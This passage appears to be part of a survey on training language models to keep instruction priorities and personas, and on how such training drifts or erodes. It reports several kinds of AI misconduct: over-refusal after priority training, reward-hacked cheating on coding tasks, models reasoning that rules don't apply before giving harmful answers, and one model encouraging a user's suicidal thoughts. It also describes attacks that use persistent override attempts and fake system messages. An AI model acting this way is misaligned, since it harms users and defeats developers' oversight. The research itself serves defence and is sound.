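*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models and found that some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and others gave neither priority. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user. Its internal state indicated which instruction it would follow, and altering that state raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. That experiment covered only four conflicts, all about style, wording or format.

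### Training a model to rank its instructions

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini to follow higher-ranked instructions under attack. They used simple rules that a program could check, such as a ban on revealing a PIN. A second model wrote, tested and improved messages meant to make GPT-5 Mini break the rules, and reinforcement learning rewarded GPT-5 Mini for resisting.

After priority training, average compliance over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, including on kinds of conflict that the training hadn't covered. The team also paid people to attack the models, with a bonus for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model. Adding a model that checked each reply lowered the rate to 7.1%. Priority training therefore makes a prompted policy much harder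 to override, but a persistent customer may still succeed.

This training can teach a model to refuse anything that resembles an attack, so the team included harmless requests that looked forbidden. Without them, the average helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613. Even with them, the model's win rate against OpenAI's o1 in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66% after training.

It also matters which conflicts a model is trained on. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) noticed that existing training sets had conflicts over how to do a task but none between two whole tasks. They wrote 9,544 artificial conflicts of the missing kind. In one, the system prompt tells the model to put the user's message inside text tags, and the user tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. The better reply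 puts the user's instruction inside the tags without following it.

They trained two small models on these pairs with DPO and measured

conflict resistance = score with a conflict / score without one

Averaged over several kinds of realistic task, this ratio rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B, with little change in performance on tasks without conflicts. Such a large improvement from such odd examples suggests that the models learned something general about which instructions to obey. In a few cases the ratio exceeded 100%, meaning that a model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign of excessive defensiveness and recommend adding examples without conflicts. They didn't test attacks designed to beat the trained models.

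A developer who uses a model judge to label such pairs could easily teach the model the wrong priority. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), judges often preferred the reply that obeyed the user and violated the system prompt. On examples from one set of such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. Both training methods above avoided this problem by using programs to determine the right reply.

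### Training a character into the weights

Priority training still leaves the policy in the prompt. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) instead trained 11 personas into three open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The personas included sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately harmful ones. A short list of first-person statements defined each persona.

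The first stage used DPO, with a larger model's replies as the chosen ones and the small model's ordinary replies as the rejected ones. The larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, had the persona in its prompt when it answered the messages. In the second stage, the partly trained model wrote 10,000 descriptions of itself, for example in the style of a Wikipedia biography, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The team then fine-tuned it on this text.

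The team tested how firmly each model held its persona by adding instructions to stop role-playing and answer as its real self, then checking whether a classifier could identify the persona from the reply. Models with a system prompt often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering kept the persona much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Training was the most robust method on average across the three models.

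A model judge also compared the coherence of the replies. The trained version beat the prompted one in 89.2% of comparisons for Llama, 93.4% for Qwen and 56.5% for Gemma, which is close to a tie. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the chosen replies used for training, so it may have favoured replies that resembled its own.

In a separate test, the original model wrote the first reply and a trained version then answered "Tell me more". With DPO alone, the classifier's F1 score for recognising the persona was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. With both stages, it was 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. The self-descriptions therefore helped the trained model express the persona after an out-of-character reply. The test doesn't show whether training beats prompting on the second turn, because both versions were trained.

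A persona is also easier to maintain than the shop's policy, because it shows in the style of almost every reply. An assistant could stay warm and caring while giving a customer bad advice about their pills.

### Trained behaviour drifts too

Even the default assistant behaviour that developers train into their models can weaken without any attack. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal states of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B when they behaved normally and when they played other roles, such as a ghost or a bard. The average difference between the two gave a direction for measuring how far a model had moved from its usual behaviour.

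They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns without a system prompt. The models stayed close to their usual state when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one case, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position. This differs from the attention account, in which the main problem is the amount of text. A frightened customer describing symptoms might therefore be a greater risk to the shop than a long conversation about tablet sizes. Position correlated only moderately with harmful replies (0.39 to 0.52), so not every shift leads to a breach. Limiting how far the internal state could move cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without hurting general performance.

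Some of the drift may come from training on single replies. *DIAL* (2026) trains a control that steers a model towards a chosen trait, but the control's effect weakened over ten turns. When half of the training requests included earlier conversation, the overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 across all ten turns, compared with 0.75 at the tenth turn without this change. Single-turn examples in URIAL's prompt had a similar weakness, so developers should include multi-turn examples whether they train or prompt the model.

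### Rewarding the opposite

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether later training on other goals removes trained behaviour. They used documents, example replies and reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, on a constitution of five rules, including avoiding harm, never gaming an evaluation and preferring certain cheeses. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rule against harm whenever a harmful request was written as a maths problem.

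The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The constitution-trained models reached 60% in the same time and roughly matched the original model by 120 steps. When the team kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some other messages, the rate still reached 65%. The rate rose about as slowly in a model whose constitution had no rule against harm, so the rule itself doesn't explain the delay.

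In 92% of the trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning included a claim that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same rewards. One such claim was that a shiv was "just a small weapon". The harmful answers were therefore not simply a result of forgetting the rules. With the constitution back in the prompt, the rate of harmful answers was still far above its original level.

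Some effects of the constitution training survived later training. When the team separately rewarded models for cheating on coding tasks, the constitution-trained models learned to cheat. But on unrelated writing tasks, they cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same rewards. The cheese preference mostly survived, while a preference for American companies often faded, even when the later training didn't reward breaking any rule.

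The experiment covers one fairly small model and deliberately rewarded behaviour opposite to its trained character. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that trained character lasted better in earlier studies, such as Anthropic's, because the later training in those studies didn't do this. A shop could accidentally create a similar conflict by training its assistant on customer ratings, since customers would probably rate correct refusals poorly. The shop should therefore retest whether the assistant follows its policy after any further training, even training that seems unrelated to the policy.

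### Who can change the policy?

Trained behaviour can also be too hard to override. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B without a system prompt until it accepted every harmful request in their test. With a system prompt instructing it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them, although the original model accepted none. In another experiment, the model was trained with reinforcement learning to cheat on coding tasks, and it cheated in 53.6% of replies even when the prompt explicitly forbade it.

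These prompts were meant to fix bad behaviours, but the same thing could happen when a developer updates a good policy. If training makes the shop's ban on medical advice strong enough to resist pressure from customers, a new line in the prompt that permits general advice about sleep may not fully override it. The trained Qwen3 in the earlier comparison of written policies had this problem when its rules changed.

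Whether a trained behaviour spreads to other prompts depends partly on the prompt used in training. Zhao and Wu's team trained 120 versions of two small models under 15 different system prompts, with behaviours such as mentioning goblins in every answer. Behaviour learned under a generic prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", usually spread. If the training prompt put the model in a state far from its default, the behaviour was more likely to stay limited to that prompt (the average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B). Earlier training without a system prompt made later behaviours spread more widely.

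A developer can use this to make a trained policy easier to remove. The team added a penalty for changing what the model does under its default prompt:

L = L_task + D_KL(f₀(y|s₀, x) ‖ f_θ(y|s₀, x))

L_task is the ordinary training loss under the chosen prompt, f₀ is the original model, f_θ is the model in training and s₀ is the default prompt. Without the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under the training prompt and 50.5% under others. With the penalty, it mentioned them in 64.0% and 6.1%. The shop could train its policy under its own system prompt with this penalty, so that replacing the prompt would switch off most of the old behaviour.

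A policy that depends on a prompt may weaken as the prompt loses influence. Zhao and Wu's team tested fixed system prompts, so it isn't clear how well the behaviour would hold up over a long conversation.

Priority training teaches the model whose instructions to follow and leaves the policy itself in the prompt, so it is another way to make the model resist users without resisting the developer. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it raised compliance from 83% to 95% in conflicts between developer and user, but compliance stayed at 86% in conflicts between the model's maker and the developer. The method also depends on the model correctly identifying who wrote each instruction, so some attackers put fake system messages in their own text.
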